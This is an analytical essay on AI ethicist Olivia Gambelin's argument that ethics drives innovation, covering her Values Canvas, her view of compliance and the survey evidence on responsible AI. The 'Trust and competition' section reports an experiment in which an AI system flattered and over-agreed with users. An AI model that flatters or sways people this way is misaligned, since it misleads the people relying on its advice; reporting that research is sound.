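# Olivia Gambelin's argument that AI ethics drives innovation

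## Who Olivia Gambelin is and what she argues

Olivia Gambelin is an AI ethicist and consultant who advises companies on building and using artificial intelligence in line with human values. She thinks ethics should help companies come up with products as well as set limits on them, though companies tend to see only the limits. She argues that a team that starts from a value such as privacy will think of products that other teams miss, and that customers will trust those products and keep using them.

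### Career and publications

Gambelin grew up in Silicon Valley and started university in physics. An adviser who knew she liked theory suggested a logic course, which got her hooked on philosophy, she recalled in *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*, a March 2025 interview on the Pondering AI podcast. She took a degree in philosophy and entrepreneurship at Baylor University in 2017. She then took a master's in philosophy at the University of Edinburgh, focusing on probability and moral responsibility in autonomous cars, according to the Machine Ethics podcast's *73. 2022 in review with Olivia Gamblin*.

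In 2019 she founded Ethical Intelligence, an advisory firm. She said in Baylor's *Not 'Can we?,' but 'Should we?'* that she did so out of frustration with a technology industry that seemed to her to be pushing "useless, lifeless gadgets". The firm has worked for companies in medicine, finance and housing. It turns general ethical frameworks into practical steps for a client's particular product, a service she calls "Ethics as a Service". In *Can AI Be Ethical?*, Ward (2025) introduces her as an adviser to both AI companies in Silicon Valley and regulators in Brussels.

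In 2024 the business publisher Kogan Page published Gambelin's book, *Responsible AI: Implement an Ethical Approach in Your Organization*. It covers how to use ethics both to find risks and to stimulate new products, with case studies from companies such as IKEA and Rolls-Royce, and includes her Values Canvas, a nine-part planning template. In Byford and Gambelin's *95. Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (2024), she told the podcast host Ben Byford that the book was for business leaders who feel they have to do something about AI and are "excited and slightly scared". She hoped specialists would find in it only a well-organised version of what they already knew.

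Gambelin writes a newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, and speaks at conferences. The agency Champions Speakers recommends her to event organisers partly because of her TEDx talk, "How Ethics Will Change the Future of Technology". Companies pay her firm for the kind of ethics advice she recommends, and organisers hire her to talk about it.

### AI ethics and responsible AI

Gambelin distinguishes AI ethics from responsible AI, two terms that many people treat as the same. In *Can AI Be Ethical?* (2024), an episode of the investment firm William Blair's podcast The Active Share, she first defined AI ethics as the practice of putting human values into technology, a definition she thinks any ethicist would accept. Her own, narrower definition treats AI ethics as a design practice, in which the practitioner examines a system and its features and asks whether the design should protect a value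 from violation or actively advance it. She uses responsible AI to mean the wider business practice of developing and using AI well, which includes AI ethics, governance, safety and regulation.

On these definitions a company can do responsible AI "without ever touching ethics", as she told Byford. A company that spends money on a model it never puts into production, or buys an AI tool that disrupts its own team's workflow, has used AI badly without harming anyone outside the company. Fixing such problems is good management, whereas AI ethics begins when the company engages with particular values. For Gambelin, these include principles such as transparency and fairness as well as human qualities such as empathy and curiosity. She thinks every company that uses AI needs responsible AI. Only some will go on to AI ethics, and she expects those companies to have a long-term advantage over competitors.

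Gambelin also uses the division in her work with clients. When a client gets stuck on an ethical dilemma, she moves the conversation to ordinary business practice, gets the foundations in place there, and returns to the dilemma once the company can act on an answer.

Byford instead sees responsible AI as part of AI ethics. He suspects that the term "responsible AI" caught on because people are averse to the word "ethics", and Gambelin agreed that they are. She also told the AI Data Analytics Network that she started out in responsible AI "back when it was still called AI ethics", which fits his account. So the distinction is probably less settled than she suggested when she told William Blair it was commonly accepted.

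Gambelin's distinction between responsible AI and AI ethics limits the evidence she can use, whether or not her definitions are the right ones. If a company can do responsible AI without ethics, then a finding that responsible AI benefits companies does not show that AI ethics does. Yet she often draws conclusions about ethics from findings about responsible AI. In the William Blair interview, for example, she cites a survey figure about responsible AI and immediately concludes that neglecting ethics is the riskier course.

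### The "iterations" essay

Gambelin argues most directly that ethics is a source of innovation in an undated essay, *Ethics in Technology: Where Iterations End and Innovation Begins*. She begins with the boom years of Silicon Valley, when, she writes, the personal computer, the search engine and the iPhone each changed how people saw the world and their place in it. In her account, success then turned risk-loving entrepreneurs into cautious investors, and companies began to sell small upgrades as innovation. She jokes that "technology that will change your life" became technology that already changed it, "now available in dark mode with stories".

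She acknowledges that several things contributed to this, but singles out a change in why people build technology. They used to build it to improve lives, but over time they came to build it for returns on investment and "exits", the sales and stock-market flotations through which founders and investors cash out. A start-up that wants a big technology company to buy it designs its product for that buyer instead of for people with real problems.

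Gambelin's remedy is ethics, which she understands in an old philosophical sense as the pursuit of the good life. In this sense, an action is right if it brings a person closer to a good life, judged by that person's own values. To apply this to technology, a company settles on its values, commits to them, and checks whether each decision about design, development and deployment serves the goal of improving people's lives. She calls ethics used this way "the essential innovation tool we've been missing".

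Applying the personal argument to a company leaves a gap, because a person judges their own life by their own values, while a company chooses the values and other people live with the product. The essay doesn't address this, but Gambelin partly answers it in her interviews. She tells companies to test their chosen values outside the firm as well as inside it, and to talk to the people they are designing for, such as nurse practitioners if the product is software for them.

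Gambelin's historical claim is weaker than her ethical one. She gives no figures for the decline, and the wish for exits is not new. Apple, which made the iPhone, and Google, which made the best-known search engine, both took venture capital within a few years of their founding, and venture capitalists invest in order to get an exit. That motive may well have grown stronger since, which would be enough for her argument, but it already existed in the years she admires. Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, is also hard to describe as a minor addition like dark mode or stories. Gambelin told Byford in December 2024 that almost no companies were using AI before it arrived, and that now they had to.

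She has nonetheless kept the view. In a March 2025 interview on Pondering AI, she repeated that work on values produces an unusual quality of innovation, but left out the story of decline. She returned to that story in *#70* of the Watson-Howland Podcast, an interview that was online by February 2026. According to the host's notes, she thinks that Silicon Valley has gone "stale", that "innovation is now iteration", and that the place badly needs people from outside the technology world. The wording may be his, but the position is recognisably the essay's.

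Gambelin's view that the AI industry of the mid-2020s is stagnant makes sense if "innovation" means something other than new and powerful technology. Much of her argument depends on how she defines that word.

### The argument step by step

Gambelin makes the argument in pieces, across the essay and the interviews. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Real innovation improves people's lives.
2. Values show what would improve them.
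3. Designing for values yields products that others miss.
4. Such products earn trust and a lasting advantage.
5. So ethics drives innovation.

Steps 1 and 2 come from the essay. Gambelin bases step 3 on what she has seen with clients. She told Pondering AI that when a company works on aligning a product with its values, it finds solutions she never sees anywhere else. Her example was a banking app designed to give users more control over their finances. Her argument for step 4 is mainly about trust. She said in the Baylor profile that nobody will use a product if customers don't trust the technology, and by 2025 she was reporting that companies that accept accountability for what they build were winning loyal customers.

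Step 4 is not needed to reach step 5. If innovation means improving lives, and designing for values yields products that improve lives, then ethics drives innovation whether or not anyone buys the products. Step 4 supports a separate conclusion, that ethics is profitable. Gambelin wants both conclusions, and the business leaders she writes for can hardly approve a budget based on step 5 alone.

### Two meanings of "innovation"

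Much of Gambelin's argument depends on step 1, though it looks like a harmless opening remark. When she describes the industry's decline, she says the original goal of innovation is to change people's lives for the better, and that the industry has been losing "true innovation". When she turns to ethics, she uses the ordinary business meaning of the word, in which to innovate is to introduce a new idea, method or device that in some way benefits the company. A few paragraphs later, she again describes the goal as changing lives for the better.

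The two meanings of innovation can lead to opposite judgments. Suppose one company invents a cancellation page so confusing that subscribers give up and keep paying. Another invents a tool that finds and cancels forgotten subscriptions, but it can't persuade anyone to pay for the tool and closes. Only the first company has innovated in the business sense, but only the second has if innovation means change for the better.

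Byford raised a real case of this kind, in which designers use the techniques of user-friendly design to manipulate people, for instance by building habits that keep them on a site. Gambelin replied, "That's just not good innovation." She said this works for a while and then crumbles, and gave Facebook as the example, saying the youngest generations no longer use it.

Her reply conflates two claims. The first, that manipulative design isn't good innovation, is a decision about how to use a word and doesn't settle how well such design sells. The second, that such design fails in the long run, is a claim about markets and could be false. Facebook is weak evidence for it. Young people have drifted away from Facebook, many of them to Instagram, but Meta, which owns both, still counted about three billion monthly Facebook users at the end of 2023.

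If step 1 is a definition, the conclusion is partly true by definition. Gambelin understands ethics as the practice of working out what makes life better and steering towards it. Innovation is making life better through something new, so we would expect ethics to help. Sales figures could not count against this, because whether a new product is an innovation in this sense depends on whether it makes life better, regardless of how well it sells.

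It is only partly true by definition, though. Gambelin concedes that a company can choose the wrong values or define them badly, but she thinks this is much less likely if the company chooses and tests them deliberately than if it just assumes its people are good. A team may also know exactly what would improve its users' lives but be unable to build it. Read this way, the argument is best taken as a recommendation about what the technology industry should aim for. Gambelin's website has a short version, which one can accept without any evidence about revenue: good technology helps people embrace being human and does not take advantage of human nature.

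The other reading is the factual claim that companies which practise AI ethics produce more new and successful products than similar companies that don't. Testing it requires a measure of success that doesn't include ethics, such as sales or survival. Gambelin makes this claim in a strong form. She told William Blair that ethics by design "always results in stronger technology", and in stronger products and companies as well. She prefaced this with "I am biased", and said she had seen the results in practice.

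That experience is some evidence for her argument, but her clients are an unusual group. In the same interview, she said that she does not try to reach companies focused on short-term gains, and described the people she does work with as hungry for more purpose in what they build. Such teams might make better products even without an ethicist. Finding out how much the ethics adds would require comparing them with equally motivated teams that never used her methods.

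## How ethics differs from compliance and how values shape products

Companies in finance, health and the media usually come to Gambelin with questions about risk. She told William Blair that they want to know which laws apply to them, what regulation is coming and what they have missed. Companies in more creative or less regulated fields are more likely to ask how privacy or fairness could help them stand out from competitors. She thinks ethics can help with both, but a company that asks only about the law never considers what it should do beyond its legal obligations.

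### Law as the baseline

Gambelin calls ethics "a very grey space", in which people have to weigh considerations and the right balance depends on the context. Once they work out a concrete answer, she says, lawmakers write it into regulation. Compliance is therefore the minimum, and ethics starts "right above that".

Gambelin's remarks on biased data show how a question might move from ethics into law. Developers could once say nobody knew that the way people label training data could bias a system. By 2024 she thought this excuse was almost no longer valid, since researchers had made the problem common knowledge and a company should have known to check for it. Once everyone in a field agrees that companies should check, it is a fairly short step to requiring it by law.

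Some companies say they will wait for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, to set out their obligations before they act. Gambelin called this a mistake when she spoke to the AI Data Analytics Network. She regards compliance as a small part of responsible AI and leaves the detailed compliance work to specialists.

It's easy to see why companies wait, though. In *The law isn't enough*, the designer Cennydd Bowles writes that he often hears people ask why they need ethics when they have the law. Countries try to base laws on some idea of good and bad, and businesses like published definitions that a specialist can interpret. A bank that asks a lawyer whether it may share customers' data will often get a fairly firm answer. If it asks Gambelin whether it should, it will probably get more questions, since she says much of her work is asking them.

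### Where the distinction holds and where it fails

Gambelin's distinction works well for a lawful product that exploits its users. Her example is the Like button, which Facebook introduced in 2009. No law forbade it, so a compliance team would have had no grounds to object, but an ethicist could have asked whether a public count of approval was good for the person who posted. Gambelin thinks Facebook had no proper way to feed research on the button's effects back into its design, and that by the time people understood the harm, the button was too embedded in social media to remove. She says that engagement drops when Instagram tests hiding the number of likes.

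Gambelin overstates the harm, however. She told William Blair that researchers had traced a rise in suicides to the button, and that she thought rates had doubled or tripled in the year after its release. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 36,909 US suicides in 2009 and 38,364 in 2010, a rise of about 4%. Even without her claim, the example shows that a company can comply with the law and still have an ethical question to answer, because a feature can legally keep people on a site at the expense of their wellbeing.

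The EU AI Act fits less well with Gambelin's view that regulation comes after people have found concrete answers. The European Commission's draft, published in April 2021, did not mention generative AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, lawmakers had to go back and decide what to do about it, while some of the larger companies complained that the rules were too strict. Gambelin tells this story herself and concludes that legal systems need to adapt faster. But in this case, lawmakers wrote rules for generative AI while people still disagreed about how dangerous it was and who should be responsible for it.

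The disagreement also continued after the Act came into force in August 2024. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) describes a continuing debate over the Act and a proposed US moratorium on AI regulation. Participants tend to assume that regulators must choose either safety and ethics or innovation. Herbosch thinks this choice is false, much as Gambelin does for companies.

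Lawmakers often can't wait for moral agreement, because companies and courts need some rule to follow in the meantime. Some laws have very little to do with morality. It doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone there does the same. Legislatures also leave some widely accepted moral rules out of the law. Almost everyone agrees that it's wrong to break a promise to a friend for no reason, but doing so isn't a crime.

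A company may even think the law requires something wrong. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, arguing that such software would put all its customers' privacy at risk, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. People still disagree about who was right. It's hard to fit this dispute with the view that ethics only adds to what the law requires, because Apple's view of privacy conflicted with the court's order.

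Gambelin's practical advice survives these objections. A company has to obey the law whether or not the law rests on settled ethics, and it will face many questions the law leaves open. Some of her other advice makes more sense without the claim about settled answers. In *AI Leaders are Replacing Regulatory Guesswork with Stable, Agile Internal Operating Models*, an article from the human-resources software company BambooHR, she recommends clear internal principles and processes, so that compliance becomes "something you layer on". The article presents this as a solution for leaders facing AI regulations that keep shifting and conflicting, treating the company's own principles as more stable than the law.

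Legal rules can also have some of the effects she credits to ethics. *Designing for the Rulebook* (2025), an article on the legal news site Above the Law, argues that companies can make more competitive products by using legal frameworks as design tools, provided they stop leaving compliance until just before launch. For example, open banking rules in the EU and Britain have since 2018 required banks to share a customer's account data with other authorised firms when the customer asks. Budgeting apps that show all of a person's accounts in one place rely on this access.

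How early a company considers a requirement may matter more than whether the requirement comes from law or ethics. A team that first considers fairness a week before launch will find ethics as much of a nuisance as legal requirements.

### Protecting a value and designing for it

When Gambelin talks about putting values into technology, she means that people should use their values to decide what to build and how, not that they should build machines that make moral judgments. For each value, she asks how to protect it and how to design for it.

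Gambelin used privacy to explain the difference to Byford. A team that wants to protect privacy looks for ways the product could violate it, such as a data leak, and tries to prevent them. A team that designs for privacy asks what privacy means to its users and whether a product could give them a better version of it. Gambelin calls the first a preventative mindset and the second a creative one. She started to describe values in the creative mindset as guardrails, then corrected herself and called them a compass.

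Her fullest example is the banking app she described to Pondering AI. The value is human agency, which here means that customers control their money and their information. If the team asks how to protect that control, it will limit when and where a customer's data can go and how the bank shares it. Gambelin thinks these restrictions are important. If the team then asks how to give customers more control than they have now, it may come up with a system of nudges that the customer is in charge of. Customers could talk to it about their finances almost as if it were another person, so they would have a kind of financial adviser inside the app, and their data would stay there.

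Asking how to design for control produced the idea of the adviser, and asking how to protect control led to the requirement that it work without sending the customer's data elsewhere.

Gambelin gave this illustration in an interview. She didn't name a bank or report any measured results, such as whether customers with such an adviser saved more or paid fewer fees. The idea is also less unusual than she suggested when she called it the sort of solution she never finds anywhere else. Since 2018, Bank of America has offered an assistant called Erica that tracks customers' spending and reminds them about bills, and the company Cleo has a chatbot that talks to people about their budgets. A bank could arrive at something similar just by asking what would get customers to open the app more often.

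If the value makes a difference, it's probably in the details. Suppose a customer is about to go overdrawn and the bank charges for overdrafts. A bank that wants the fee could have the adviser keep quiet or recommend a loan, while a bank that takes the customer's control seriously would have it warn the customer in time, and would let the customer choose which warnings to get. Byford had mentioned that designers can turn nudging against users, so it matters a lot that Gambelin's customer controls the nudges.

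Gambelin has since been working on a version of the design question in which the value belongs to the user instead of the machine. Her example is curiosity. A system that recommends random subjects is curious in a shallow way, but a curious person also needs confidence, some appetite for risk and an ability to cope with uncertainty. She wants to know what kind of AI system would help its user be curious. She told Pondering AI in 2025 that she didn't have the answers yet and that the research would go into her next book. The banking app already fits this approach, since it is meant to give the customer more control.

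Researchers have worked on designing for values since the 1990s, in an approach called value sensitive design. The approach's website, Value Sensitive Design, recommends distinguishing the designer's values from those of the people a product affects, and considering people it affects only indirectly. This would be a useful addition to the banking example, because a tool that gives one holder of a joint account more control may leave the other with less. A team that asked both of Gambelin's questions only about the customer using the tool could miss this effect.

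### Choosing and defining values

A team needs a value in mind before it can ask either question. Gambelin recommends looking for values in the law, the standards of the company's industry (medical ethics, for example) and the company's stated values, according to Charlene Li's *Check Your Ethics (To Your Business Outcomes)*, an article drawn from a livestream with her. Values that appear in all three become primary, and the company's decisions must reflect them. The company then writes a secondary set to use when primary values conflict. Gambelin therefore treats the law as a source of values, even though she puts ethics above it.

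Suppose a lender's primary values include transparency and privacy. A rejected applicant asks why, but a full explanation would reveal details about other borrowers. If simplicity is a secondary value, the lender might mention only the one or two things in the applicant's own file that mattered most. It's not obvious why a less important value should settle a conflict between more important ones. The rule is probably most useful for helping a team reach a decision, since Gambelin says many companies get stuck on this kind of conflict, which she calls "moral overload".

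The company then has to define its values in enough depth for people to use the definitions as a reference in different situations. Gambelin's example of a bad definition of privacy is the slogan "we don't steal your data", which she thinks covers perhaps 5% of the cases a team will meet. Her quick test is that anything you would proudly shout from a rooftop is probably not a definition.

She recommends definitions that are "living" and "layered". A living definition is one the company revises when it doesn't cover a new case or when following it does harm. In a layered definition, the company writes a root definition, each business unit adapts it, and each product team works out what the value means for its own product. A bank's root definition of control might give customers a say in who sees their data. The sales department would need to know whether that lets it use customers' spending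 records to sell them mortgages. The team behind the adviser would need to know what the adviser may remember from one conversation to the next.

The banking app shows why a team has to decide what it means by "control" before that value can help much in choosing what to build. Gambelin's version of control keeps the customer's data inside the app, whereas the open banking rules give customers control by letting them send their data to another company. Both versions are reasonable, but they lead to different products.

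A company that can revise a definition can also weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. Gambelin recommends testing the definition both inside and outside the firm, which gives some protection against this. Employees can report whether the definition helped them make decisions. Outsiders may reveal that the company has misunderstood them, for instance by assuming that control means more settings when its customers want fewer decisions.

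### The Values Canvas

Once a company has chosen and defined its values, it can use the Values Canvas to work out how to act on them. Gambelin designed the canvas because people kept telling her they didn't know where to start or what they were missing. She took the idea from the Business Model Canvas, a chart of nine areas that entrepreneurs consider when they start a company.

Her canvas also has nine elements, three in each of three pillars. In Pursuit of Good Tech's *Values Canvas* explains that the people pillar covers who builds or uses the AI, the process pillar how they do it, and the technology pillar what they build or use. Each element stands for a need the company has to meet for its values to affect its work. The company maps what it already does, and any gaps show where to spend time and money next.

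The three elements of the people pillar are educate, motivate and communicate. Education trains people in what the company's values mean for their work. Motivation gives them a reason to use that training, for example by including the values in their performance targets. Busy employees will ignore a cumbersome new procedure if nothing rewards them for following it.

Communication is about whether people tell each other what they are doing. Gambelin has often met teams whose members agree that the company's values are important but give different answers when she asks how those values work in practice. Sometimes one person has spent six months looking for a solution that a colleague has had for a year.

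A small company can cover all three elements with one quarterly workshop. In Gambelin's example, the workshop trains staff on fairness, rewards people who find new ways to reduce bias, and gives them half the session to discuss their work. Larger companies may have the resources for a separate solution for each element. In either case, she wants the solution to suit how the company already makes decisions. If teams are used to making their own decisions, a rigid procedure from above will cause friction and people will stop using it. Sometimes adding a step to an existing tool is enough.

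Gambelin also fits the framework to the kind of decision, and Li's article describes two types. For a specific, recurring decision, she suggests adding something like one more box for the team to check. Executives need a more flexible framework and training in assessing new situations against the company's values instead of relying on gut feeling. She recommends reviewing these frameworks at least once a year.

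Two of the three pillars concern people and their working practices because Gambelin thinks AI problems start there nine times out of ten. She says these affect the outcome far more than something like a metric for checking whether a model is fair. The figure is her impression, and she may well see more of these problems than an engineer would, because companies bring her in to work with leadership and design teams.

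### Why risk comes first

The third chapter of Gambelin's book, "The Duality of Ethics", covers managing risk and innovation. She told Pondering AI that the two are "an and situation", but she encourages companies to start with risk. She compares this to plugging the holes in a leaking water tank before filling it, and to washing the dishes before watching television. A team that goes straight to innovation will probably miss a regulation or a serious risk, and will keep wondering whether it should be doing what it's doing. A team with guardrails in place can create with more confidence.

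Gambelin concedes quite a lot to people who see ethics as slowing innovation. By her account, most companies should first use ethics to set restrictions, and a company that skips this step is in trouble however creative it is. Unlike them, she doesn't think ethics has done its job once the restrictions are in place. She thinks the company can then ask what it should build given its values.

She also thinks the restrictions help with that second stage, because people who know where the limits are can stop worrying about them. The host of Silicon Zombies goes further in describing *Innovation & Integrity*, a podcast episode with her, and claims that constraints themselves drive innovation. The banking app is only limited evidence for this, because the rule against sharing data shaped the adviser, but the idea of having one came from asking what would give customers more control.

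If companies have to deal with risk before they innovate, some will never innovate. Regulations keep changing, new risks turn up, and Gambelin acknowledges that smaller firms are short of money and staff for managing risk. Her book partly avoids this problem with a framework that sets the focus for each value separately, on either risk or innovation. A bank could concentrate on preventing privacy violations while it designs new products around customer control. Gambelin told Byford that a mature company balances the two approaches, and that some industries suit one better than the other.

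Kogan Page also lists Nvidia and NatWest among the organisations in the book's case studies. In August 2024, Gambelin's newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, published a Values Canvas case study, "Seeking Domain Feedback for AI Alignment". Cases like these can show how a company applies the method, but establishing that it made the company more innovative would require a comparison.

When the AI Data Analytics Network asked Gambelin for tangible results, she said some clients had saved time and resources on governance, and one had prevented a lawsuit by catching a problem in its data early. Others had found that their employees felt more confident in their work. She gave no names or figures, and nobody can be sure a lawsuit would have happened. One would also expect the governance savings and the avoided lawsuit from managing risk well, and none of the three results is a new product.

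## What the business evidence shows

Gambelin told William Blair that companies using responsible AI practices reduce their risk of AI failure by 28%, a statistic she says she quotes "all the time". She compared this with a normal failure rate of 86–93% and said that most remedies reduce that rate by only one or two percent. The 28% figure is the main one she offers for the business value of her work, and it combines two different kinds of failure.

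### Where the 28% comes from

Gambelin credits a report by MIT and BCG, almost certainly the 2022 study by the business journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Mills, Singer and colleagues write in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* that companies have nearly 30% fewer AI failures if they prioritize scaling responsible AI over scaling AI itself.

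Steven Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, told VentureBeat and CIO Dive about a different comparison, between companies that had mature AI and a leading responsible AI programme and companies that had mature AI alone. This comparison is more useful, since a company that delays scaling its AI will have fewer failures partly because it has fewer systems.

Nearly a quarter of respondents said their company had experienced an AI failure, which could be anything from a technical lapse to harm to the public. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures* puts the share at 70% and doesn't explain the difference. Both shares are well below Gambelin's 86% failure rate, so her figure must come from somewhere else.

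Gambelin didn't name a source for her range, but it probably comes from figures for AI projects that never deliver anything. In 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would produce wrong results because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. People now often repeat this as a finding that 85% of projects fail, as the interviewer does in Packt's *Why AI projects fail*. A similar figure, 87%, refers to projects that never go into production. VentureBeat used it in a 2019 headline about data science, and it still appears in articles such as OpsMatters' *Why 87% of AI/ML Projects Never Make It Into Production*.

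Other estimates of the failure rate are much lower. Gartner (2022) found that 54% of AI projects on average moved from pilot to production, though this figure leaves out projects that never reached a pilot. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the failure rate for generative AI projects at half.

Responsible AI could reduce the number of AI systems that cause harm while increasing the number of projects that never deliver. For example, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down female candidates. The project never delivered, but scrapping it kept a biased system from doing more harm.

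The 28% is also a relative reduction. If 25 companies in 100 would otherwise have an AI failure, cutting that number by 28% leaves 18, a drop of 7 percentage points. If 90 projects in 100 fail, as Gambelin's range implies, the same relative cut would leave about 65, a much larger drop of about 25 points, but the survey didn't measure that effect.

### The 2022 survey

According to BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research*, the survey covered 1,093 executives in 22 industries and 96 countries, all from organisations with annual revenue above $100 million. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022), in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, explain that an algorithm grouped the organisations by how widely they had introduced responsible AI and how much their programmes covered. The most advanced group, which the researchers called "leaders", made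 up 16% of the sample, or about 175 respondents.

Mills and colleagues report how many respondents in each group credited responsible AI with a business benefit:

| Reported benefit | Leaders | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better products and services | 50% | 19% |
| Brand differentiation | 48% | 14% |
| Faster innovation | 43% | 17% |

These gaps are too large to be sampling error, and the first and third concern the benefits Gambelin promises. But only 52% of respondents said their organisation had a responsible AI programme, and an organisation without one can't credit it with a better product. If BCG counted those organisations among the others, they would lower the figures in the right-hand column.

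MIT Sloan Management Review's *RAI Enables the Kind of Innovation That Matters*, an earlier article about the survey, gives results for 619 respondents, more than 40% of whom reported better products. Based on BCG's percentages, the share for the whole sample is only about 24%. The leaders are still ahead in the smaller group, where 70% of them reported better products and 64% faster innovation, but the size of their lead depends on who is in the comparison.

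The article also includes a panel of 22 experts, 19 of whom disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation. Some of them used "innovation" much as Gambelin does. An Airbnb product head, for instance, suggested that equitable AI may be the only innovation we want. Executives who said in the survey that innovation had sped up may have meant the word in this sense, or only that they were launching products faster.

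The failure figure is less reliable than the product figures. If 18% of leaders had a failure when 25% would be normal, the difference is about 12 companies. Mills's comparison depends on even fewer companies because it leaves out leaders without mature AI.

All these results depend on what executives said about their own organisations. In an earlier survey of 1,034 large organisations, BCG compared executives' overall impression of their responsible AI programme with their answers to 21 detailed questions. About 55% of the organisations were less advanced than their executives believed. Executives may also overstate what a programme has achieved. But the leaders' real advantage on failures could be larger than they reported, because a company that checks its AI carefully will find problems that a careless one misses.

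The survey can't show that the programmes caused the benefits, either. A rich, well-managed company can afford a thorough programme and would probably make good products without it. BCG also has an interest in the findings. It sponsored the research, according to Sayed's version of *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* for the journal's Middle East edition, and Renieris and colleagues note that Mills's job includes helping clients set up such programmes.

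Even if the programmes did cause the benefits, those benefits might not come from ethics in Gambelin's sense. The programmes combine fairness and environmental impact with safety and governance, and the published results don't separate them. The researchers also define responsible AI as serving individuals and society "while still achieving transformative business impact". That makes commercial success part of the definition, which is awkward in a study of whether responsible AI leads to commercial success.

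### Regulation and the later surveys

The researchers surveyed 1,240 people in 2023. About half of the organisations were subject to regulations that weren't written for AI but applied to their use of it, as is common in finance and healthcare. BCG says these organisations accounted for 13% more leaders than the others and reported detecting fewer AI failures (32% compared with 38%).

This suggests that compliance is more valuable than Gambelin implies when she calls it a baseline. Legal duties may push companies to build the processes she recommends. Banks and insurers may also have done better because they already had large risk departments.

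The 2023 survey also found that 53% of organisations relied entirely on AI tools from other companies. These organisations can protect a value by choosing their suppliers carefully, but they have less opportunity to design for it.

In the 2025 survey, 85% of the 1,221 respondents were implementing responsible AI, but only 25% had a mature programme. BCG calls the 25% a slight increase from 16% in 2022, but doesn't mention that 29% counted as leaders in the 2023 survey. The share may have fallen since then, although the samples differ. Many companies had written policies and trained their staff but had not developed proper ways to test their systems.

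Of the respondents, 87% said people or groups inside their organisation mainly held it accountable for its use of AI, and only 7.5% named outside regulators. This fits Gambelin's emphasis on a company's own values better than the 2023 result does. For evidence of business benefits, however, BCG's article cites an earlier finding from the joint research that leaders are twice as likely to see them.

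### Responsible AI and patents

Some support for Gambelin's argument comes from academics with no consulting business to promote. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied large US companies in the S&P 500 from 2011 to 2021. It measured how much executives talked about responsible AI on earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors, and compared this with the patents each company obtained the following year.

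Companies whose executives talked more about responsible AI went on to obtain more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. This held after the researchers allowed for company size, research spending and how much executives talked about AI in general. But the link is modest. The simple correlation between such talk and patents was 0.16, compared with 0.46 for research spending, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

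The results varied a lot between principles. Talk of users' autonomy and of explainable AI predicted more patents, which lends some support to Gambelin's idea of a banking app that gives customers control. Talk of fairness predicted fewer, though the evidence was weak. The researchers suggest that work on fairness may take staff away from research and make companies more cautious.

Talk of avoiding harm also predicted more patents, but talk of doing good had no detectable effect. One would expect the opposite if designing for a value produces more innovation than protecting it. Xiong and colleagues think doing good may be too broad and long-term an aim to show up quickly in patents. It is also easy for executives to tell investors that their company does good.

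The link between responsible AI and patents was weaker in high-tech industries, the ones Gambelin most wants to change. The researchers suggest that companies there already innovate so much that attention to responsibility adds less.

Companies that talk about responsible AI may not practise it, and their patents may not lead to successful products. A company could also patent an effective way to keep people scrolling. The main analysis compares different companies within an industry, so well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and innovation. The link remained after several statistical corrections for this, but the researchers acknowledge that unobserved differences, such as managers' values, may still affect the results for individual principles. This is a serious limitation for Gambelin's argument because her own clients are so motivated.

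Gartner (2025) offers some indirect evidence about governance. In its survey, 45% of leaders in organisations with high AI maturity said their AI projects stayed in use for at least three years, compared with 20% in organisations with low maturity. Gartner points to strong governance and to choosing projects for their business value and technical feasibility, all of which a company could do without considering ethics.

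### Trust and competition

Gambelin expects ethical products to earn customers' trust, and transparency is one of the values she mentions most often. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them and agreed with them too readily. One group saw no label, and each of the other groups saw a warning of a different severity. A basic notice that the system was AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery or its effects slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of using it again.

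The warnings did little to stop the system's advice from swaying people, and people felt just as understood by it. A company that was honest about this product would lose some customers without doing much to protect the rest. Gambelin would presumably tell the company to fix the flattery instead of labeling it, but the experiment didn't test that fix. A competitor that kept the flattery without disclosing it would still have an advantage, at least at first.

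*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a case study of major AI organisations, argues that competitive pressure can conflict with responsible governance. Competition would probably encourage ethics if it brought business benefits quickly, but Stackpole, in *New report documents the business benefits of ‘responsible AI’*, says companies in the 2022 survey took three years on average to start seeing benefits. Many companies will be reluctant to wait that long while a rival is launching products.

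### Whether manipulative products fail

Facebook, Gambelin's example of a manipulative product that crumbled, has lost teenage users. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 32% of American teenagers said they used it, down from 71% about a decade earlier.

Facebook has done extremely well since it introduced the Like button in 2009, though. Its revenue grew from $777 million that year to about $200 billion in 2025, by which time it was called Meta, and by that autumn more than 3.5 billion people a day were using at least one of its apps. Meta could still decline, but if 16 years isn't long enough to test Gambelin's claim, the claim is not much use to a manager deciding what to build next year.

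Gambelin's own account of Instagram also weakens her argument. If engagement drops whenever Instagram tests hiding likes, then a feature she considers harmful is good for business. Since 2021 Instagram has let users hide like counts, but it still shows them by default.

Gambelin wrongly linked the button to a sudden jump in suicides. She may have been thinking of slower changes among teenagers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the suicide rate for girls aged 15 to 19 doubled between 2007 and 2015. That period began two years before the button existed, and the figures don't show what caused the rise.

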